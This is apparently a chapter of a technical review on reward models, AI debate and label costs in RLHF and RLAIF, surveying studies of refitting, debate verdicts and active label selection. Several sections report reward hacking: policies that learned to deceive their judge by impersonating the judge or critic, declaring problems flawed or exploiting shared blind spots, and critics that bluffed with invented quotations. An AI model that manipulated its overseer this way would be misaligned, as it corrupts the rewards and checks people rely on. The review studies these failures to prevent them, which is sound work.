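To test what the later reviews had contributed, Ye and Benton saved the reward model from each round of the story experiment and used it to train a new policy from the start. The reward models from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the one from the first round, which was trained only on reviews of the untrained policy's stories, did not. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well on early outputs, and the difference appeared only after several hundred updates. The later reward models were also trained on more reviews in total, so the test can't show how much of the benefit came from reviewing optimized stories in particular.

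Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied refitting with much smaller models and more runs, usually eight per method. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels in place of a human, and the distilled reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. The gap between the distilled models' scores and the larger model's narrowed over four rounds of fresh labels, with most of the benefit in the first three. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels.

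Wolf and colleagues also found that policies rarely recover from over-optimization. Policies that continued from an over-optimized predecessor did poorly even with a better reward model, and restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice. Ye and Benton also found over-optimization hard to reverse, which is why their rubric experiments used so many reviews to catch it early. Restarting takes computing but no expert time. When expert time is scarcer than computing, a developer might use the first runs mainly to produce outputs worth reviewing, then train the final policy from the original one.

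A third study complicates the case against scalar reward models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on the choices of a simulated rater built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They updated a scalar reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. For the same number of choices, this produced a much better policy than conventional training on choices all collected in advance. The reward model scored about 32 answers for each choice the rater made, a label ratio of roughly 0.03. Earlier attempts to update this often had tended to collapse partway through training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every answer.

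Their best version also chose which answers to compare. For each prompt the policy wrote 16 answers, and the rater saw the pair that 100 small networks attached to the reward model disagreed about most. With this selection added to the frequent updates, the method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the conventional run on 200,000. Ye and Benton had found that selection made no difference, but they used it only to pick the handful of reviews that would fit in a prompt, whereas Asghari and colleagues used it to pick every comparison the reward model learned from.

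The simulated rater was itself a scalar reward model whose choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so a scalar student had the right form to copy it. That may not be true of an expert who reasons through each case. The other likely explanation is the time between refits. Ye and Benton's scalar model went hundreds of updates without one, long enough for the policy to find its errors. Frequent correction may make up for much of the information a scalar score leaves out.

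### A model in the expert's place

All of these training experiments use a model as the overseer, and usually the same model supplies the training labels and judges the final policy. A policy can then succeed by exploiting the overseer. When Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring outputs, they found that the policy had learned to deceive the overseer instead of answering well. Changing the overseer's instructions to guard against the trick did not work. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not part of the experiment, in a public test of creative writing. An 8-billion-parameter policy outranked several leading models of 2025 on that test.

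The reward model in that case had copied its overseer closely enough to reproduce the overseer's blind spots. A high performance gap recovered can't rule this out, because the ceiling policy is trained against the same overseer and may exploit the same weaknesses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a partial safeguard in which a stronger judge from a different model family rescores the policy every 20 updates. A judge that is uniformly too harsh or too lenient will still reveal over-optimization, since a constant error can't make its scores fall while the training scores rise. The safeguard fails when both judges overrate the same kind of output, as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 did.

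Human experts would probably be harder to distill than Opus. Ye and Benton describe Opus's reviews as quite variable, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points between scores for the same story, but call Opus a simplification of real expert preferences. People on a panel would also disagree about what makes a story good, and few of them would write thousands of detailed critiques. In the planning task, the policy and the expert also came from the same developer. Similar training may have made the expert's judgments easier for Haiku to learn, and could help explain why the untrained grader did so much better on planning than on stories.

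Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data began to over-optimize at different points. The gap between 35 percent for prompts and 80 percent or more for fine-tuning on stories is probably too large to be luck, but the gap between 80 and 100 percent might be. In both tasks, the expert can read the full text of about 1,000 words and judge it unaided, so the reward model has everything the expert had. Neither task tests whether written reviews would help a reward model predict verdicts that depend on a debate or on helpers' answers.

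## Debate as a source of labels and as a live reward

Debate is meant for outputs that are harder to judge than the stories and plans in Ye and Benton's experiments. When the judge is an AI, a developer can either train a reward model on the debate verdicts or skip the reward model by holding a debate about every rollout and using each verdict as the reward.

### Labels from a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how well a weaker model labels a stronger model's answers. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Hidden tests and target grids showed which answers were correct. In each debate, a proposer answered the problem and a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer. Both argued for two rounds, and then the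 judge ruled the answer correct or incorrect.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, because the judge hears only from the model it is grading. In earlier experiments, consultants had to argue for a wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues instead let the consultant defend the answer it had chosen, which made consultancy harder for debate to beat.

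They scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalizes a judge for accepting everything. For one class of answers, with h for hits, f for false alarms and m for misses:

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h+f+m}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. In the score for correct answers, a hit is a correct answer the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong answer it accepts, and a miss is a correct answer it rejects. In the score for wrong answers, a hit is a wrong answer it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge who accepts all 100 is right 70 percent of the time, but its two F1 scores are 0.82 and 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge who accepts 63 of the correct answers and 9 of the wrong ones is right 84 percent of the time and has a macro-F1 of 0.81.

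| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy (points) | Correct verdicts the judge checked for itself, consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | 14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | 15.7 | 100% / 100% |
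| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

Only the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate.

### When a critic helps

In the three pairs that gained, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could from the answer alone. In the other two pairs, the critic had no meaningful lead over the judge. The critic was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairs, so that alone wasn't enough for a gain.

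Where debate helped, the judge treated an objection as a claim to check, for example by tracing the input that supposedly broke a program. The judges in the last two rows more often just summarized the objection. The last column of the table shows how much less the gpt-oss judge checked for itself when it had a critique to read.

Both failures involved a weak critic and an uncritical judge, so the five pairs can't show whether either alone would make debate fail. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an account of the work updated in June, Elasky and colleagues instead describe the condition as a minimum level of judge capability. A capable judge can also gain little from debate. When they gave the transcripts from the first pair to a judge as large as the debaters, macro-F1 under consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while debate stayed at about 0.84, so debate's advantage shrank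 from 14.0 points to 3.3.

In the three pairs that improved, the judge accepted a share of wrong answers that was 7 to 10 points lower with debate than with consultancy, while the share of correct answers it rejected barely changed. This helps a reward more than rejecting fewer correct answers would, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it, while rejecting a correct one withholds a reward that the policy may earn on another attempt.

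### One critique per label

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three pairs that gained, judges who saw only the answer and this statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. A developer who wants labels can therefore collect one critique and one verdict instead of four speeches and a verdict. A second consultant did not provide the same benefit as the critic. On the programming problems, judges who heard two consultants defend their own answers did not reliably do better than judges who heard one, and the smallest judge did worse.

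In the same three pairs, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, so a reward model trained on these verdicts would learn something close to the critic's opinion. The critic formed that opinion from the problem and the answer, before any debate. On these tasks, an answer-only reward model could in principle match the debate if it were as capable as the critic and could reason as the critic did. A small scalar model might not be able to do this. The developer could also train directly on the critic's opinions, without the judge, but only if the critic had no reason to mislead.

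### A debate for every rollout

Most early experiments that trained debaters measured the judge's accuracy, not the quality of the answers a policy would give on its own. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on questions about long texts and rewarded them according to a judge model's confidence. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Its accuracy did not improve in this way when a consultant was trained to persuade it without an opponent. The earlier *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* found no significant gain in accuracy. In both projects the researchers assigned each debater a side, so half the time a debater had to defend the wrong answer.

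Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the policy choose its own answer. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) Their policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the competition-style mathematics problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. One rollout went as follows:

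1. The policy, in the role of Alice, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The same policy, prompted to act as Bob, reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and rules on Alice's final answer eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of rulings in her favor, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight accept her answer, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

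The researchers kept the true answers out of this reward and used them only to measure progress. They also trained one policy on the judge's rulings without a critic, and another on the true answers.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate closed 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. That percentage is uncertain because the gap is under five points and the result for training on the true answers comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the share would have been 37 or 57 percent. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one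 problem as independent.

What happened after the peak matters more in practice. With the judge alone, the policy soon over-optimized and its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's rulings tracked the truth for much longer. Levelling off is safer for a developer who has no true answers with which to locate the peak.

The policies trained without a critic learned to manipulate the judge by declaring problems flawed, using authoritative language, and inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. These impersonations appeared in about 90 percent of solutions by 30 percent of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth, performance on new problems suffered more for the policy learning from true answers than for the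 policy learning to please the judge. This may be because the tricks work on almost any problem, while a mathematical method works only on some.

### Critics that exploit the judge

Bob's word limit was essential because in preliminary runs without it, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, as the judge was biased toward long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post accompanying the paper that accuracy collapsed in these runs. The limit prevented this but may also have kept Bob from explaining subtle errors. Even with it, he used bold type and capital letters and quibbled over the wording of problems. One prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did, because his reward depended on Alice losing.

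Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), who ran a similar experiment with smaller models and easier mathematics problems. There the critic learned to harshly criticize every solution, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer's accuracy still rose, and with the weaker of two judges it rose more than under consultancy, though each method was run only once.

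The policy's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, because the policy learns from differences in reward between answers to the same problem. If a harsh critic cuts the acceptance rate of correct answers from 90 to 30 percent and of wrong answers from 40 to 5 percent, correct answers still get a higher average reward. A reward model trained on these verdicts could also learn to rank correct answers above wrong ones, but it would need more verdicts because most correct answers would be labeled incorrect.

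Kenton and colleagues saw similar bluffing when they weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a rebuttal brought accuracy close to that of the normal judge without a rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference, which matches Elasky and colleagues' finding for labels. A single critique may therefore be enough for a judge that checks it, while a more gullible judge also needs the rebuttal.

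### Whether the critic has to train

In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a critic that was never trained was no better than the judge alone. They concluded that Bob, the critic, has to learn alongside Alice. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), working with the research group Arcadia Alignment, found less need for this. To avoid the expense of reinforcement learning, they generated 50 answers to each problem and selected the ones that scored best. They also generated 50 critiques of each answer, and a weaker judge estimated the probability that the answer was correct after reading each critique.

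To imitate training, they calculated what would happen if the policy drew n of its answers at random and kept the one with the highest score. With N answers in the pool, the chance of keeping the answer ranked k from the bottom is:

$$P(k) = \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the chance that no draw beats the answer, and the second is the chance that every draw is worse than it. With 50 answers, the top answer has an 18 percent chance of being selected in ten draws, up from 2 percent in a single draw. The same method can select the critiques that lower an answer's score the most, which simulates a trained critic.

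On programming problems, selecting answers by the judge's score alone raised the scores but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no significant difference to accuracy on programming problems, puzzles or formal proofs. But the main experiment covered only 28 problems, and the researchers say they can't rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

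Best-of-ten selection also puts less pressure on a fixed critic than a full training run, which gives the policy time to learn which errors the critic misses. If a fixed critic is good enough, a developer can distill debate by collecting its debates in bulk and training a reward model on the verdicts. But if the critic must keep adapting to the policy, old verdicts reflect only the flaws that an earlier critic could expose, and the reward model will need new verdicts.

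### What a live debate costs

Adding a critic to each rollout requires more rulings and slows training. In Kenton and colleagues' design, about half the rollouts train Bob instead of Alice, and the judge makes eight rulings per rollout. Training Alice on 100,000 rollouts therefore takes about 1.6 million rulings instead of 800,000, because Bob needs roughly another 100,000 rollouts. The researchers also had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and accuracy took more updates to peak.

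The text can be cheap to generate. Wells and colleagues estimated that running and training a 30-billion-parameter model would cost about 2.50 dollars per update of 512 short debates, or half a cent per debate. Arcadia Alignment paid about 500 dollars for 52,500 calls to the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning turned off, or about one cent per call. At that rate, one critique for each of 100,000 rollouts would cost around 1,000 dollars. Long private reasoning or rollouts of millions of words would raise this figure.

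By comparison, 3,000 expert verdicts cost 300,000 dollars in the first section's example. Cost alone gives little reason to distill an AI judge that is good enough, but it remains a reason when the judge has to be a person. At ten minutes per transcript, a person would need more than eight working years to judge 100,000 debates. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to supply most rewards of this kind, with people designing the rules of the debate and auditing the results.

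Live debate involves a form of distillation even without a reward model. After training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton discard Bob and keep only Alice's first answer. The trained policy then has to produce, without a critic, answers that would have withstood criticism, much as X in iterated amplification learns to answer without asking subquestions.

### Distilling the verdicts of a debate

No published study appears to have trained an answer-only reward model on debate verdicts and then trained a policy on that model's scores. Some work with similar names does not use debate verdicts. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) trains a model on answers that a group of models chooses by majority vote, and *Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (2025) turns discussions with stronger models into preferences that train a student model directly. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) gives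 a weak model debate arguments as context during its training and reports that debate can help it extract reliable information from a stronger model.

The closest experiment covers only the first half. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), Sang, Wang and colleagues had a 1.8-billion-parameter model judge answers to science questions. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 of these verdicts to classify answers without help.

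| Help for the judge | Accuracy of the judge's labels | Accuracy of the trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Three rounds of debate | 66.7% | 82.2% |
| Background facts from a larger model | 74.9% | 84.8% |

Debate did not improve the labels, so the classifier had nothing extra to learn from it. The judge seems to have been too weak to follow the arguments. Asked directly, it correctly denied that organic chemistry is the study of hydrogen, but after reading a debate it accepted the claim. Giving the judge background facts did help. As the last row shows, its labels became 7.3 points more accurate and the classifier trained on them became 2.2 points more accurate, so a model that receives no assistance can keep some of an assisted judge's advantage. However, the same 7-billion-parameter base model supplied the facts, so the classifier may already have known much of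 what the judge needed to be told.

The experiments by Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate with a stronger judge would supply better labels than these. They don't show how many labels a reward model would need, or how it would score answers from a policy trained against it. Kenton and colleagues tested their judge against such a policy, but there Bob read every new solution and could point out each new trick. An answer-only reward model would have to detect the trick without Bob's help, so it might lose the robustness that made debate worthwhile.

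In a side experiment relevant to this question, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob on the true answers to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, and he learned to do so reasonably well on new problems. A capable model can therefore learn to check this kind of mathematics from the solution alone, given accurate labels. However, the solutions came from a fixed model, so none had been optimized to fool him. Bob learned much more slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, possibly because the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade. If so, debate verdicts would be less accurate labels than the critic's knowledge would allow.

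The form of the verdict may also matter. When Kenton and colleagues trained a policy without a critic, it exploited the judge faster if the judge chose the better of two solutions than if the judge assessed them one at a time. Researchers could use this setup to test distillation directly, by saving verdicts from several stages of debate training, fitting an answer-only reward model to them, and training a new policy on its scores. Checking the new policy's answers against the true ones would show whether its accuracy levels off, as accuracy did with live debate, or peaks and falls, as it did with the judge alone. Tasks without checkable answers would need a different measure, such as the verdicts of a stronger judge that takes no part in training.

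## How many labels published training runs bought

When the overseer is a person, a developer can pay for verdicts on only a small share of the rollouts. In 2016, Paul Christiano described this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The policy acts in every episode but observes its reward in only a few, and it has to learn from the others too. A reward model makes that possible by predicting the missing rewards.

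Christiano later said that if the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the policy, the developer must consult it on fewer than one in ten of the policy's actions. At one in ten, oversight costs as much as the policy, which doubles the total cost. He added that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how much it helps.

### What a run costs

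The rule follows from a simple formula for the total cost of a run:

$$C = N(p + s) + V v + R f$$

N is the number of rollouts. For each rollout, p is the cost of having the policy write it and learn from it, and s is the cost of having the reward model score it. V is the number of verdicts, and v is the price of each. R is the number of times the developer trains the reward model, including the first, and f is the cost of training it once. The label ratio is V/N, which should stay below p/v under Christiano's rule.

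Suppose a run has 100,000 rollouts at 5 cents each, and scoring each one costs another cent. The developer buys 3,000 expert verdicts at 100 dollars each and trains the reward model four times at 500 dollars each. The total is 5,000 + 1,000 + 300,000 + 2,000, or 308,000 dollars, and 97 percent of it goes to the experts. A verdict costs 2,000 times as much as a rollout, so Christiano's rule would allow only 50 verdicts for the run. A developer who needs thousands will have to spend most of the budget on experts.

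The experts account for a smaller share of the total cost when rollouts are expensive. If each rollout were a long task that cost 20 dollars to run, the rollouts would cost 2 million dollars, compared with 300,000 dollars for the experts, and the rule would allow 20,000 verdicts.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari video games using people's choices between short clips of play. They estimated that 5,000 choices cost about $36 in labor, and computing cost $25. Halving the number of choices would have saved $18 of the $61 total, and they concluded that further savings in labels were already bringing diminishing returns. But they priced the labor at the US minimum wage, and their contractors answered in three to five seconds. At $100 per verdict, the same 5,000 choices would have cost $500,000.

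### Label ratios from 2017 to 2026

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the same method to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. Both runs are old. The Atari players were small networks, and the largest summarizer had 6.7 billion parameters. The table compares them with two recent studies that used a model in place of human raters. Figures marked "est." are calculated from each run's settings.

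| Run | Verdicts | Rollouts scored | Label ratio | Refreshes of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari (2017) | 5,500 | 2 million clips (est.) | 0.003 (est.) | Continuous |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries (2020) | 64,832 | 117,000 per pass through the posts (est.) | 0.55 for one pass, 0.06 for ten (est.) | After each large batch |
| Wolf and colleagues, instructions (2025) | 4,000 | At least 24,000 (est.) | At most 0.17 (est.) | Four rounds |
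| Asghari and colleagues, conventional run (2026) | 200,000 | 400,000 (est.) | 0.5 (est.) | None |
| Asghari and colleagues, efficient run (2026) | 20,000 | 640,000 (est.) | 0.03 (est.) | Every 64 verdicts |

Ye and Benton's ratios of 0.05 to 0.20 fall inside this range. The range is wide partly because the runs are counted in different units. An Atari game has no natural rollout, so the first row divides 50 million timesteps into clips of 25, the length that people judged. Dividing the verdicts by timesteps instead would give 0.01 percent. People saw about 0.55 percent of the clips, since they compared two for each verdict. In the paper, Christiano and colleagues put the share of interactions with feedback at less than 1 percent, while their abstract on the conference website gives about 0.1 percent. A run that collects verdicts on single steps of reasoning needs another unit.

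The summarization figures depend on how many times training passed through the posts. Stiennon and colleagues had 123,169 posts and held out about 5 percent. The number of verdicts also varies by source, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) counts 92,000 comparisons in the released dataset. The estimate for Wolf and colleagues assumes at least one rollout in each of 6,000 training steps per round, so the true ratio is probably much lower.

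In the 2017 study, training on 700 human choices nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari was harder, and with 5,500 choices the programs learned a good deal on most of the seven games but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, where short clips can be confusing to judge. For Reddit posts, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human choices to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries.

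Label counts from simulated raters may underestimate how many human labels are needed. Christiano and colleagues compared the two. On the robotics tasks, human choices were half as useful as choices computed from the true reward at worst, and equally useful at best. On most Atari games, a set of human choices often did about as well as a simulated set 40 percent smaller. The researchers suggest this could be due to human error, inconsistency between contractors, or contractors' uneven work rates, which could bunch labels up in one stage of play.

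### Why old verdicts go stale

The same study shows that training can fail even when the label ratio looks adequate. In one Atari test, Christiano and colleagues collected 5,000 choices before training began instead of spreading nearly the same number over the run, and the results were poor. In Pong, some programs learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The labels described how an untrained program played, which no longer resembled how the trained one played.

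More labels of the same kind would not necessarily have helped. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a reward model trained on the starting policy's outputs can stay wrong about a later policy's outputs even with unlimited labels. They assume that the reward model cannot represent the overseer's judgment exactly. Training therefore produces the closest fit on the starting policy's outputs, which may not be the closest fit on the later policy's outputs.

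Suppose a reward model can only learn whether longer answers are better or worse, while the expert prefers longer answers up to 200 words and dislikes anything beyond that. If the starting policy writes 100 to 200 words, the reward model learns that longer is better, and a million more verdicts on such answers would confirm it. The policy then learns to write 400-word answers, which the expert dislikes.

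Ackermann and colleagues try to correct the reward model without buying new labels. They retrain it on the old comparisons, but give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. With c for the chosen answer and r for the rejected one, the weight of a comparison is:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

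A comparison counts four times as much if both answers have become twice as likely, and a hundredth as much if both have become a tenth as likely. The method repeats this correction at intervals because retraining after every policy update would take too much computing. Ackermann and colleagues report significantly better results than standard methods on Reddit summaries and general instructions.

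The weights can become extreme in long texts. If training makes each word of two 200-word answers 2 percent more likely, the weight on that comparison is about 2,750. A few comparisons then count for far more than the rest. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest possible weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so if that weight doubles, keeping the same limit on sampling error takes four times as many labels. Raising the weights to a power below one can reduce the problem. At a power of 0.1, the weight of 2,750 falls to about 2.2, but this also gives up part of the correction.

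Reweighting also needs old data that contain some relevant outputs. In theory, a language model gives every possible answer some probability, which satisfies the mathematical condition. But if none of 3,000 labeled answers has 400 words, the reward model can learn that the expert dislikes answers of that length only from new verdicts, not from reweighting the old ones.

### When to refresh the reward model

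The Atari researchers bought verdicts throughout training, but at a falling rate. They collected 500 choices from an untrained policy. After that, the rate at point T in the run was roughly proportional to:

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

The rate is half its starting value when T reaches 5 million and a tenth when T reaches 45 million. Most of the labeling budget therefore goes to making the reward model usable early, with some kept for situations that only a skilled player reaches. Christiano and colleagues took the candidate clips from the latest play and trained the reward model on only the most recent 3,000 labels, so that old labels would not outweigh new ones.

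Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches rather than updating the reward model continuously, as an earlier project had done. That project's labelers liked its summaries, but its researchers did not. Working in batches left time to train the labelers and check their work. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

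*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) lists which models wrote each pair of summaries in the released training data. In about two-thirds of the pairs, both summaries came from people or from models trained only to imitate people. The rest include at least one summary that an earlier reward model had helped to select or train. Judging by the model names, there were at least three such reward models, and more than 12,000 pairs compare the outputs of policies trained against the third. Most of the labels therefore went to text that had not been optimized against a reward model, even though the project kept updating its reward model.

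Whether to keep old labels is a separate choice. Wolf and colleagues collected labels for 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds and got the best results by keeping all of them. Training the reward model on a sample of 1,000 drawn from all rounds worked slightly better than using only the newest labels but worse than using the full collection, so most of the benefit seems to come from having more labels. The Atari study instead kept at most 3,000 labels, since its reward model trained alongside the policy and new labels had to affect it quickly.

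Keeping the labels from earlier rounds adds a little computing but no expert time. Over four rounds, the reward model processes 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and then 4,000 labels, or 10,000 in all instead of 4,000. Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from earlier rounds by averaging their scores or their weights. With 70 million parameters, this was no better than using the latest reward model alone. By the fourth round, with 160 million parameters, averaging the scores worked nearly as well as training on all the labels.

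After one round, the true score collapsed to below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive at the same distance, however the researchers combined the labels. Some over-optimization remained even as the gains tailed off, and it was easy to miss. Wolf and colleagues found that the two reward models could have similar average scores but different spreads, and the difference in spread grew again late in training in every round. A developer who tracks only average scores may therefore refresh too late.

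Checking agreement on new outputs is a better trigger than a fixed schedule, but small checks are imprecise. If a reward model agrees with the expert on 80 of 100 new outputs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 72 and 88 percent. After the test, the developer can add the expert's verdicts to the next training set.

Refreshing the reward model after every few verdicts, as Asghari and colleagues did, is practical with a simulated rater that answers at once. Eight experts who each review one output an hour would need a working day for a batch of 64, and 47 working days for 3,000 verdicts. The policy would either wait for them or keep training on slightly old scores. In the Atari study, the policy kept training, in parallel with the reward model and the human raters.

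### Choosing which outputs to label

A developer can also try to make each verdict more informative. The usual method trains several reward models, or several small networks on top of one, and asks the overseer about the pairs on which they disagree most. If network z gives answer y a probability P of beating answer y′, the method picks the pair with the largest variance across networks:

$$\max_{y,\,y'} \; \mathrm{Var}_z\big[P_z(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

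Suppose four networks judge three pairs:

| Pair | Probability that the first answer wins, by network | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.10, 0.80, 0.20 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 |

The method requests a label for pair A because any verdict will contradict some of the networks' predictions. It skips pair B because the networks all predict that the overseer could prefer either answer. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

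Early results from selecting what to label were mixed. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and picked those on which three networks disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than picking at random, and they called their measure of uncertainty crude. Ye and Benton found no benefit from selection, though their result covers only reviews that went into a prompt.

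Later work is more favorable. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) reports that active selection reached high performance with far fewer queries than random pairs did. The best method that used only a single reward estimate favored answers with high predicted rewards. According to Asghari and colleagues, that work improved the reward model but left the language model unchanged. They put the savings in the earlier literature at two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts than theirs.

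*ActiveDPO* (2025) selects which pairs to label for direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. It measures how differently a new pair would change the model compared with the pairs already labeled, which directs the labeling budget toward unfamiliar answers. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) describes a related method that also considers the language model's uncertainty about its own answer.

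Pair C shows the weakness of relying on disagreement. If all four networks are right, skipping the pair saves money. But if they all overrate the same trick, the method will never send examples of it to the overseer, and the policy will learn to use it. The hundred networks in Asghari and colleagues' method all take the same internal representation of an answer as input, so none of them can detect a flaw that this representation leaves out. A developer could guard against this by having the overseer label some of the highest-scoring outputs whether or not the networks agree, since training makes those outputs more common.

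A reward model can also refer the outputs it is uncertain about to the overseer, which then supplies the reward directly, as *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) proposes. If the reward model referred 3 percent of a run of 100,000 rollouts, the overseer would give 3,000 verdicts, all on the current policy's outputs. Referral would miss the same shared errors, because they don't raise the reward model's uncertainty.

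### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues project that the tenfold saving they measured would grow to a thousandfold, with a million choices doing the work of a billion. The projection rests on fitting the win rate against the starting policy, w, to a curve in the number of choices, n:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods, and the measured and projected savings together imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the efficient method. Increasing its choices tenfold therefore has the same effect as increasing the conventional method's choices 150-fold. If the true ratio were 1.8, a million efficient choices would replace about 230 million conventional ones instead of a billion.

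Nobody could check the conventional side of the projection with people, because a billion choices at one minute each would take more than 8,000 working years. The longest conventional run had 200,000 choices. The curve also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison, so it can't represent a method that levels off before reaching that point.

Even the measured tenfold saving in labels comes partly from extra computing, not just from selection. The conventional run generated two answers per prompt and trained on both. The efficient run generated 16 and trained mainly on those the reward model ranked highest and lowest. It scored about 1.6 times as many answers as the conventional run while using a tenth of the labels. The extra computing is worthwhile when labels are expensive, but the conventional method might also have done better with 16 answers per prompt.

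The baselines also differ in how often they retrain the reward model. Asghari and colleagues included a version that retrains periodically, as Stiennon and colleagues did, but its first retraining came after 25,600 choices, so it had not yet retrained when they measured the tenfold saving at 20,000. Their online version without selection is a better comparison, because it updates after every 64 choices and also draws 16 answers per prompt. The version with selection did better still, which suggests that choosing the pairs also helps.

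All of these methods collect only a choice between two answers. For outputs too complex to compare directly, Asghari and colleagues suggest having an AI explain why one answer is better and asking a person to check the explanation. They mention debate as an example. Each judgment would then take longer but provide more information than which answer won.

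## AI feedback and expert rubrics in laboratory training

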